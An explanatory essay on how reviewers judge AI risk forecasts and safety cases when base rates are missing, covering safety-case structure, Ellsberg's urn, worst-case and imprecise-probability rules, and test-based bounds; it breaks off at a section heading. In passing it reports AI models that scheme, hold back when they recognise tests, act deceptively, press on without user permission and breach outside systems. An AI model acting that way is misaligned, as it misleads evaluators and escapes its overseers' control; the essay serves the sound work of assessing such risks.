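# Human judgement under ambiguity when evaluating AI risk forecasts and safety cases

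## What reviewers of AI risk judge and what they are not told

Ambiguity is uncertainty about a probability. Someone facing it senses that information is missing and that having it would change their estimate. Psychologists and economists have studied judgement under ambiguity since the early 1960s, mostly with bets, insurance and medical choices. People in AI companies, outside testing organisations and governments now review assessments of the harm that frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could do. They face ambiguity because they have no past events to count for the worst of those harms. Here, a reviewer is anyone who judges an assessment that someone else wrote.

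### Forecasts, risk reports and safety cases

Sometimes reviewers judge a single number, a forecast of the probability that a defined event will happen, usually by a defined date. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, meaning a person with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, gave 0.38%. Reviewers can't wait for the outcome to score these two forecasts, as they could with a forecast about next year's election.

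A risk report is a developer's published assessment of the catastrophic risk from its own models, and it usually ends by rating that risk in words. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated that risk "very low, but not completely negligible", and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the reasoning.

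A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators and engineers formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965, and aerospace, car making and healthcare adopted it later (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument as two premises. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at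 least one of these. DeepMind's researchers based the first premise on published literature and their own threat modelling, and the second on tests with stand-in tasks. The conclusion follows logically from the premises, so any doubt about it must be doubt about one or both of them.

### The parts of a safety case

Feakins and colleagues discuss a published template that includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Suppose a developer makes this claim about a new model after giving it 40 hacking tasks.

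- The claim is the statement that the developer wants the reviewer to accept: the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.
- The evidence is a result or a body of data: the model solved none of the 40 tasks.
- The argument is the reasoning that joins them: any system able to mount a novel attack would solve at least a few of these tasks, so a system that solves none cannot mount one.
- A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it stands, undermines the claim or a step towards it. Perhaps the testers allowed only one attempt per task. Perhaps the model recognised the test and held back.

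Feakins and colleagues object that the template puts the evidence directly under the claim, with no argument between them. A reviewer's disagreement will usually be with that argument. Reviewers will accept that the model solved none of the tasks, but they will dispute whether that failure is much evidence about real attacks. If the developer never wrote that step down, the reviewer has no stated reasoning to object to.

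Defeaters also differ in how hard they are to answer. The developer can address the doubt about single attempts by rerunning the tasks with twenty attempts each. More runs do much less to address the doubt that the model held back, because a model that recognised the first test may recognise the next. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. That standard is demanding when a doubt, like this one, has no probability attached.

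### Estimating, grading and advising

Reviewers of AI risk forecasts and safety cases do three separate jobs, which they often combine into a single judgement. Estimating the risk means giving a probability of harm and saying how bad the harm would be, since the international standard that Feakins and colleagues use defines risk as the combination of the two. Grading means recording a verdict, in words or numbers, on a claim, its evidence or its reasoning. Advising means recommending whether to continue training, release the model, restrict it or wait.

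The usual wording of a safety case makes it easy to confuse three judgements: how large the risk is, how well that estimate is supported, and how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) treats "the system is safe enough" as interchangeable with the statement that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A reviewer who agrees with that statement accepts all three judgements at once, while a rejection alone doesn't show which of them the reviewer disputes.

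Grading the evidence, estimating the risk and recommending a decision are separate judgements, and a good result on one can easily accompany a bad result on another. A developer may document a weak model badly, in which case the evidence deserves a poor grade even though the catastrophic risk is close to zero. Careful testing may also show that a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, in which case the evidence deserves a high grade and the risk is high. Merging the judgements also makes it easy to count a doubt more than once. A reviewer who finds a gap in the evidence may lower the grade, raise the risk estimate and recommend delay, and a committee that reads these as independent findings will count the same doubt three times.

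To give advice, a reviewer needs information that neither an estimate nor a grade contains. A nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues point out, so somebody has to decide how much risk to tolerate. British safety regulation uses the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner of a risk may go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. To apply that principle, a reviewer must know what further measures would cost and what the system is for. Feakins and colleagues also note that if the possible harm is the end of humanity, its severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability dominates the calculation. They think the principle eases this difficulty, but it does so by leaving the matter to the risk owner's judgement, without supplying the missing probability.

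For these reasons Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers ask at the start which decision a safety case is meant to support. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as exploratory research.

### Base rates and reference classes

To estimate the chance that a valve will fail within a year, an engineer starts by counting how many valves of the same type failed last year. If 20 out of 10,000 failed, the base rate is 0.2%. A base rate is how often an event occurs in a group of comparable cases, called the reference class. The engineer then adjusts the base rate for evidence about this valve, such as its age or a patch of rust.

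No AI system has so far caused a catastrophe of the size that these documents address. That record covers only a few years and a few dozen leading models, so it is compatible with a wide range of rates. People therefore borrow a rate from a reference class of other events, and their starting estimate depends mostly on which class they choose. Someone who groups advanced AI with powerful new technologies will start low, because very few inventions have come near to ending civilisation. Someone who groups it with encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one will start considerably higher. Both choices are defensible, and no data show which is right.

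Recorded AI incidents are hard to turn into a base rate for catastrophe, although they look like a better reference class and there were plenty of them in 2026. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. California's attorney general, who sued the company in November, described the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi wrote of "tens of thousands of incidents" when discussing a Florida action against the same company, and would also like OpenAI to count every attempt by a model, including those that safeguards stop. The numerator can therefore vary a hundredfold with the definition of an incident. The denominator is no more certain, since it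 could be models, training runs or hours of agent work. Even an agreed incident rate would leave open how many breaches it takes, on average, to produce a catastrophe.

Researchers also disagree about how much harm the event must cause. An influential AI safety case framework by Clymer and colleagues defines catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Barrett and colleagues found no definition of severe harm in DeepMind's safety case, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A death toll of 300 would meet the second definition but not the first.

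A developer can also point to years of use of earlier models without disaster, but the next model is designed to be more capable. *British PM to create AI committee*, published by UA.News, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that there was no reliable evidence that existing methods are sufficient to control substantially more powerful systems. If that is right, good behaviour by earlier models is weak evidence that more powerful ones can be controlled.

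Reviewers can mistake measured percentages for base rates. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures are how often models behaved covertly in test scenarios, so the scenarios are the reference class. To estimate the chance that a deployed model schemes, let alone succeeds in doing serious damage, a reviewer has to add steps whose frequency nobody has measured.

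### Ambiguity, known odds, disagreement and vague words

Someone who bets on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls faces risk, because the outcome is uncertain but the odds are known. If the urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, the bettor faces ambiguity, because they also lack a fact about the urn that would change their estimate. Daniel Ellsberg made this contrast famous in 1961. Most reviews of catastrophic AI risk resemble the second bet, except that the reviewer may not even know what kind of evidence would supply the missing fact.

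Disagreement between experts often accompanies ambiguity but is a different thing. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of about eight on the probability of extinction, but every one of them could have felt sure of the answer. A whole panel could also agree on 1% without reducing the ambiguity, if each member privately regarded the figure as a guess.

Vagueness is a problem with the wording, so the writer can fix it. "Very low" might mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million. If Anthropic wrote "below one in a thousand" instead, readers would know what the company meant, but not how well supported the number was. Reviewers can distinguish vagueness, disagreement and ambiguity by asking what would reduce each. Clearer wording removes vagueness, finding the specific point on which experts differ may reduce disagreement, and only more information about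 the system or the world reduces ambiguity.

Reviewers of AI risk lack some information because nobody has it, and some because the people who have it have not shared it with them. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to judge four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards, that strong testing does not draw out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees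 only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Transluce, which is grading the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, cannot share results on internal-only models with the public.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired objected that such a structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants hidden. thezvi judges that the access falls well short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The terms do include one valuable provision, which lets Apollo state that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how a refusal or redaction limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers then know that information is missing and roughly what it concerns. It also matters who withheld the information, because a developer may know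 whether a fact it withholds suggests more or less risk.

### Who reviews at the end of 2026

Much of the reviewing happens inside the companies. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines under which a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior people, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and that each should be able to veto the run. The guidelines also call for written dissents in the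 form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that the plan has failed and explain why. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages (research in sandboxes, use by employees, release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI had already held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to press on without the user's permission. But the company writes the safety case, appoints the internal reviewers and sets the standard they apply. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for one way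 such documents can fail, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on frontier developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives government bodies powers to check their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) present this as a way to produce evidence for later policy when acting early and acting late both carry risks. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The Illinois law goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

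California also has new laws on the reviewers themselves. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as Random Lengths News reported in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. His advisers suggested that state officials, rather than the companies, might choose each company's auditor. The apparent aim is to protect auditors from the "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that Rif Saurous of METR described to a state Senate hearing in October, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

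In Britain, outside review still depends on the developers' consent. The AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. The committee wants a new regulator with legal power to require independent verification and to delay or prohibit deployment. Under its proposal, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, the regulator would enforce the requirements, and ministers answerable to Parliament would decide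 which risks society should accept.

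## The theory of judging when a probability is missing

A reviewer who has no base rate still has to give advice. Theorists disagree about how, in a dispute that goes back to a puzzle about an urn. Some think the reviewer should settle on a single number and treat it like a measured failure rate. Others think a number with little evidence behind it should carry less weight in the decision, and they have proposed several ways to reduce that weight.

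### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The reader bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
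|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often prefer to bet on red rather than black, and on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Each choice looks sensible on its own, because the chance of red is exactly 1/3 and the chance of "black or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

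Yet no set of probabilities fits both choices. Every bet pays either $100 or nothing, so a bettor guided by probabilities would prefer the bet more likely to win, whatever their attitude to risk. If r, b and y are the bettor's probabilities of red, black and yellow, preferring red to black means that r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that b + y > r + y. Subtracting y from both sides leaves b > r, which contradicts the first choice.

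People with a definite belief about the mixture would choose differently. Someone who thinks the urn holds 20 black balls should take red and then "red or yellow". Someone who thinks it holds 40 should take black and then "black or yellow". Someone who thinks it holds 30 should be indifferent both times.

Ellsberg questioned people informally, and later experiments measured how common the pattern is. Many of the people he questioned were experts. Some of them, including the economist Paul Samuelson, avoided the contradiction. Others saw it, reconsidered and kept their choices. According to Ellsberg, these included Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms the choices violate.

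### One subjective probability

Savage showed in 1954 that a person whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they gave every event a definite probability and chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes to them, weighted by those probabilities. A reviewer needs no statistics to have a probability of catastrophe, because it is whatever number explains the bets the reviewer would accept.

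The usual urn choices violate an axiom called the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, if two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment shouldn't affect the choice between them. If the ball is yellow, the bets on red and on black both pay nothing, while the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. Nothing else differs between the pairs, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". The axiom is hard to fault, because if the ball is yellow, the choice makes no difference, and if it isn't, both pairs offer the same choice between red and black.

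One objection to Savage is that a single number doesn't show how little evidence it may rest on. A reviewer might say 1% after an afternoon's reading or after a thousand relevant tests, and the calculation treats the two answers alike. Savage acknowledged the difficulty, noting that people feel "sure" of some probabilities and "unsure" of others and that the theory had no place for the difference. Ellsberg wrote that a defender of Savage would reply that the estimate already includes the bad possibilities at their proper weight, so giving them extra weight counts them twice.

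That reply is strong when the reviewer must decide now and can learn nothing more. When the reviewer can wait or run more tests, even a follower of Savage would treat the two 1% estimates differently. The next result will probably change the afternoon's estimate a lot and the tested one very little, so further testing is more useful for the afternoon's estimate.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who sided with Savage, considered a bettor who tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. The chance of winning is then half of b plus half of y, which is 1/3 whatever the mixture, the same as for red. A bettor who is free to pick the colour therefore has no reason to pay extra for red. Ellsberg knew of this trick and worded his questions so that people couldn't use it. AI reviewers usually can't use it either, because releasing a model is a bet on one particular side.

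Savage's theory also gives a reviewer no starting probability. The traditional advice is to assign equal probabilities to possibilities when one has no reason to think any of them more likely than the others. That works fairly well for black and yellow balls. For AI, it makes the probability of catastrophe 50% if the reviewer lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 67% if the reviewer lists biological catastrophe, cyber catastrophe and no catastrophe.

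### The worst case over a set

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start with a person who has too little information to form one probability and so considers a set of them. This person finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option for which it is highest. In the urn, the bet on red is worth $33 on average, while the bet on black could be worth nothing. The bet on "black or yellow" is worth $67, while the bet on "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33. The rule therefore gives the usual choices of red and "black or yellow".

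Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person follows this rule if and only if their preferences meet five conditions, three of which are standard. The fourth is a weakened form of the usual independence axiom, which requires that mixing each of two options with the same guaranteed outcome does not reverse the preference between them. The fifth is a taste for hedging, meaning that the person finds a mixture of two equally good options at least as good as either one, as with Raiffa's coin.

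The theorem doesn't help reviewers choose the set of probabilities, because Gilboa and Schmeidler infer the set from a person's preferences. The choice matters for catastrophic risk because a reviewer who includes even one probability of catastrophe near 100% will oppose release whatever the tests show, as long as that probability stays in the set.

Ellsberg had proposed a milder rule, in which the bettor takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with their confidence in the estimate as its weight. Suppose $100 is worth 6 units and nothing is worth 0. With a confidence of 1/4, red scores 2 and black 0.5, while "red or yellow" scores 2.5 and "black or yellow" 4. If a sample from the urn raises the confidence to 3/4, black rises to 1.5 and "red or yellow" to 3.5, so the preferences for red over black and for "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" weaken as evidence comes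 in.

Ellsberg pointed out that the rule favours familiar courses of action, whose risks people think they know, and that this confidence may come from overlooking something. The rule could lead a developer used to scaling to keep scaling, and a regulator used to withholding approval to keep withholding it, even if both are equally ignorant.

The most damaging criticism of worst-case rules is that learning something can lead a person to choose the bet they had thought worse. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives an example, restated here in Ellsberg's colours. A person who prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" can find out, before choosing, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black. A ball that isn't yellow must be red if the urn has no black balls, but is red only one time in three if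 it has 60 black balls and 30 red ones. The chance of red is therefore between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the worst-case rule picks red. The person ends up with "red or yellow". If they see this coming, they will pay to avoid being told, and a safety reviewer who paid not to see a test result would be hard to defend.

A person can escape the reversal by sticking to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that sunk costs can then change what the person chooses. Suppose the prize is 10 and the person can pay 3 at the start to add a prize for yellow. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, someone who paid the 3 bets on black, while someone who didn't bets on red. Both face the same remaining choice, and the payment can't be recovered.

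In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that information keeps its value for such people, but they lack a way to commit themselves. If they could bind themselves in advance to bet on black, they would have no reason to refuse the news. More generally, nobody can have full freedom in their attitude to ambiguity, judge each choice only by what still lies ahead, and always carry out their original plan, but any two of the three are possible. The reply shows that worst-case reasoners can be coherent, though they must give up one of the three. A review body can avoid much of the resulting difficulty by writing down, before testing starts, which results will lead to which decisions.

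Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain the urn choices in a way that matters more for AI than the formal dispute does. They think people are wary of unknown odds because in ordinary life the person offering a bet may have rigged it, and that people carry this good habit into experiments where nobody can change the odds. Reviewers of a risk report are often in the ordinary situation, because the developer chose the tests and decided which results to publish. A reviewer who is more cautious about what the developer left out is then drawing a reasonable inference about the developer, and could do so while using a single probability throughout. The economist Nehring, commenting on the same dispute, takes the middle position that a rational person seeks choices that hold up across the plausible probabilities but need not avoid ambiguity as such.

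### Imprecise probabilities

A reviewer can also report a set of probabilities without adopting a pessimistic rule. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 10%, then on this view the honest belief is the whole range. When new evidence arrives, the reviewer updates each probability in the set separately, which is the standard method according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. According to the same entry, the lowest and highest values don't capture the whole belief. In the urn, black and yellow each have a range from 0 to 2/3, but the two ranges don't show that the probabilities always add up to 2/3.

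Adam Elga objected that people with imprecise probabilities can turn down a certain gain. Suppose a bettor's probability for some hypothesis runs from 10% to 80%. One bet loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But the first bet's expected value ranges from a $5 loss to a $12.50 gain, and the second's from a $7.50 loss to a $10 gain. Since neither is clearly worth taking alone, the bettor may turn down one and then the other.

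Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not shown that the principle behind this objection favours only single probabilities. In practice, a bettor who considers the two bets together will take both. A committee is similarly protected if it considers related decisions together, but not if it considers them months apart.

Risk managers still mostly use single probabilities. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, collected about 370 publications and found that probabilistic methods predominate. They left imprecise probability out of their classification because it only partly matches the methods in common operational use. They also use "ambiguity" to mean vagueness or conflicting interpretations, so an engineer and a decision theorist who both call a risk ambiguous may mean different things.

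### Weight of evidence and missing information

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the size of a probability from the amount of evidence behind it, which he called weight. Every relevant new fact adds weight, whether it raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Someone who knows that an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls gives red the same probability as someone who knows only that the balls are red or black, but with much more weight. Keynes also doubted that every probability has a number, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* recounts.

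Keynes had trouble explaining how weight should affect a decision. If 1% is the right probability on the present evidence, it is unclear why it should matter that the evidence is thin. The statistician I. J. Good partly answered this in 1967 by proving that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision for someone who follows Savage's rules. Low weight is then a reason to look for more evidence before deciding, though the proof doesn't cover decisions that can't wait.

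Weight is also hard to measure. A second round of testing that contradicts the first adds relevant evidence and so increases the weight, but a reviewer may well feel less sure than before. Ellsberg accounted for this by defining ambiguity by the reliability and agreement of the information as well as its amount.

Psychologists Frisch and Baron argued in 1988 that ambiguity affects decisions because people sense that information is missing. But some information is always missing. Someone betting on a draw from an urn with a known 50:50 mixture doesn't know which balls lie near the hand that will draw one, and knowing that would be just as useful as knowing the mixture in an urn where it is unknown. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, use this example to explain that people react only to the gaps they notice. Golman, Gurney and Loewenstein, in *Information Gaps for Risk and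 Ambiguity*, add that the reaction depends on how it feels to think about the gap. People tend to avoid a bet when the open question is unpleasant to think about and may seek it out when the question is pleasant. Noticing or disliking a gap doesn't show how much the missing fact matters.

Frisch and Baron argue that ambiguity can affect a choice for several good reasons, but that these don't count against expected utility as the standard, because any such standard prescribes the best decision given what one knows. Ritov and Baron apply this to a hypothetical vaccine that kills 5 children in 10,000, when the disease kills 10. If researchers then discover that all the vaccine deaths occur among the 100 children in every 10,000 who are susceptible, and that no test can identify them, a parent knows that an important fact is missing, which is whether their child is susceptible. But the child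 has a 1% chance of being susceptible and, if susceptible, a 5% chance of dying from the vaccine, so the risk is still 5 in 10,000. The discovery gives the parent no reason to refuse the vaccine, although it made some participants in Ritov and Baron's experiments more reluctant.

On this argument, missing information should affect the decision if someone can get it in time and with reasonable effort and expense, or if its absence is evidence, as when a developer withholds an unfavourable result. Otherwise the reviewer should go by the best estimate.

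AI reviewers can fairly object that the parent in the vaccine example knows the overall risk, 5 in 10,000, and they don't. Without such a figure, they can't do the calculation. In that case, Frisch and Baron's position depends on Savage's claim that the reviewer can always form some probability, and anyone who rejects that claim can reject the conclusion.

### What a passed test shows without a base rate

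Despite this dispute, the schools agree on part of a reviewer's job, because that part needs no base rate. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and a new model passes. Dangerous models pass 10% of the time and safe ones 95% of the time, so the pass is 9.5 times as probable if the model is safe. This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours safety.

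To calculate the probability that the model is dangerous, the reviewer needs Bayes' rule and a prior, which is the probability before the test. The rule is simplest in odds. A prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9 that the model is dangerous. Passing the test divides those odds by 9.5, giving 1 to 85.5, or a probability of about 1.2%.

| Probability of danger before the test | Probability of danger after a pass |
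|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.11% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 9.5% |

Two reviewers can agree completely about the test and still differ by a factor of about 900 on the risk. Without a base rate, a reviewer can therefore grade the evidence but can't state the risk. A reviewer can also work backwards from the risk the decision-maker will tolerate. If that is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, the pass is enough only for people whose prior was below about 8.8%. Reviewers can reach this conclusion without agreeing on a prior, and the decision-maker then knows that the dispute is over whether the prior should be below that threshold.

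A reviewer who uses imprecise probabilities could keep the table's whole range of priors. A range of 0.1% to 50% before the test becomes 0.01% to 9.5% after a pass, which is some progress. But a reviewer who is entirely open-minded and starts with the full range from 0% to 100% will still have that range after any number of passes, because Bayes' rule never moves a probability of 0 or 1, and for any finite number of passes, some priors are close enough to 1 to stay high. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, raises this problem for people who adopt sets of probabilities out of respect for the evidence. They can avoid the problem by leaving out the extreme priors, but the evidence alone doesn't justify doing so.

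The likelihood ratio needs evidence too. To measure the 90%, testers need models that they know to be dangerous, and in practice they must use stand-ins, such as models deliberately trained to misbehave. If truly dangerous models would recognise the test, so that it catches only 50% of them, the ratio falls from 9.5 to 1.9. A pass then lowers a 10% prior only to about 5.5%. With a ratio of 9.5, two independent passes would give a combined ratio of about 90, but passes by a model that recognises the test are not independent.

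### The bound from trials without failure

Developers often have a run of trials without a failure but no measured error rates for the test. If the trials are independent and each has probability p of failure, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual method is to find the value of p at which this chance is 5%, and to treat any higher value of p as implausible.

Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

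The imaginary model solved none of its 40 hacking tasks. If a solved task counts as a safety failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5% (the exact figure is 7.2%). Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million. Testing alone therefore can't support the very low figures that people want for catastrophes.

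The bound assumes that the trials are independent, that p is the same on each, that the testers notice every failure, and that the trials resemble the conditions of use. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for a model that can tell when it is being tested. Independence is also doubtful. If all 40 tasks depend on one skill that the model lacks, they are closer to a single trial.

People also tend to misread the 95%. It means that someone who calculates bounds this way will set them too low in at most about 5% of cases, whatever the true rate. It isn't the probability that this model's rate is below 3/n, which would again need a prior. For example, a reviewer might start with a 99% probability that the model solves 10% of such tasks and a 1% probability that it solves none. After 40 failures in 40 tasks, this reviewer should still be 59% sure of the 10% rate.

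### When the argument itself may be wrong

Safety cases usually reach low risk estimates by argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo nuclear test and got 15, largely because they had treated one isotope of lithium as inert, a mistake that more careful arithmetic couldn't have corrected.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out how to allow for such errors. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

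P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety document normally gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in ten thousand. The chance of a flaw then adds one in ten million to the risk, a hundred times the published figure. Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into wrong theories, wrong models and wrong calculations, and they use retractions of scientific papers to estimate roughly how often published arguments fail.

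The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. If an argument gives a 3% risk and has a 1% chance of being flawed, the total risk lies between 2.97% and 3.97%, whatever the risk would be if the argument is flawed.

A critic can fairly ask where P(X | not A) should come from. A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw doesn't make the catastrophe likely. It leaves the reviewer where they were without the argument, and for AI they have no base rate to start from. Ord and colleagues' formula can't supply the missing probability, but it does show that nobody should accept one in a billion as the total risk without a reason to think that the risk from the case where the argument is flawed is also tiny.

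Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) avoid the missing number by assuming the worst about it. Their paper, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, deals with an expert who claims that a system's probability of failure on each use is below y, and who has doubt x that the claim is true. With probability 1 − x the claim holds, and the failure probability is at most y. With probability x it is false, and the failure probability can't exceed 1. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most

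(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

With 1% doubt about a claimed failure rate of one in a million, the bound is about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt, so strengthening the claim to one in a billion would barely change it. An expert could lower the bound to one in a thousand by claiming one in ten thousand with 99.91% confidence, but few people could justify that much confidence in an argument about a new kind of system. If an engineer is 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, the worst case is about one in 100, so promising one in 1,000 is less cautious than it may seem.

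That worst case is almost certainly more pessimistic than what anyone believes. It treats any error in the claim as certain failure, although a system that misses a target of one in a million might fail one time in 100,000. If the system would fail one time in a thousand in the doubtful case, the total failure probability falls from 1% to about 11 in a million. DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities needed for scheming. If that argument were mistaken, the model might be able to scheme, but it would still have to do so and succeed before it caused harm. A reviewer who uses a lower figure has to say how often a capable model would cause severe harm, and nobody has measured that. The bound is best read as the highest failure probability consistent with the claim and the doubt alone, and anyone who reports a lower one should give the extra evidence for it.

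Past use can supply some of that evidence. Suppose a system with the same 1% doubt and one-in-a-million claim has since completed 1,000 independent uses without failing. This rules out a system that always fails. The worst remaining case is a failure rate of about one in a thousand, which had a 37% chance of producing the clean record. Multiplying 1% by 37% by one in a thousand gives 3.7 in a million. Adding the original one in a million brings the bound to about five in a million, roughly 2,000 times lower than before. The calculation assumes that the next use is like the last thousand. A model that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to do harm, or a more capable successor, would break that assumption.

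## Laboratory experiments on judging with missing probabilities

Psychologists and economists have repeated Ellsberg's bets with cash prizes, and many people show ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones. But the preference shrinks, vanishes or reverses in some circumstances. Several experiments recorded people's probability estimates as well as their choices, which matters for reviewers because they have to give both estimates and advice.

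### Felt competence

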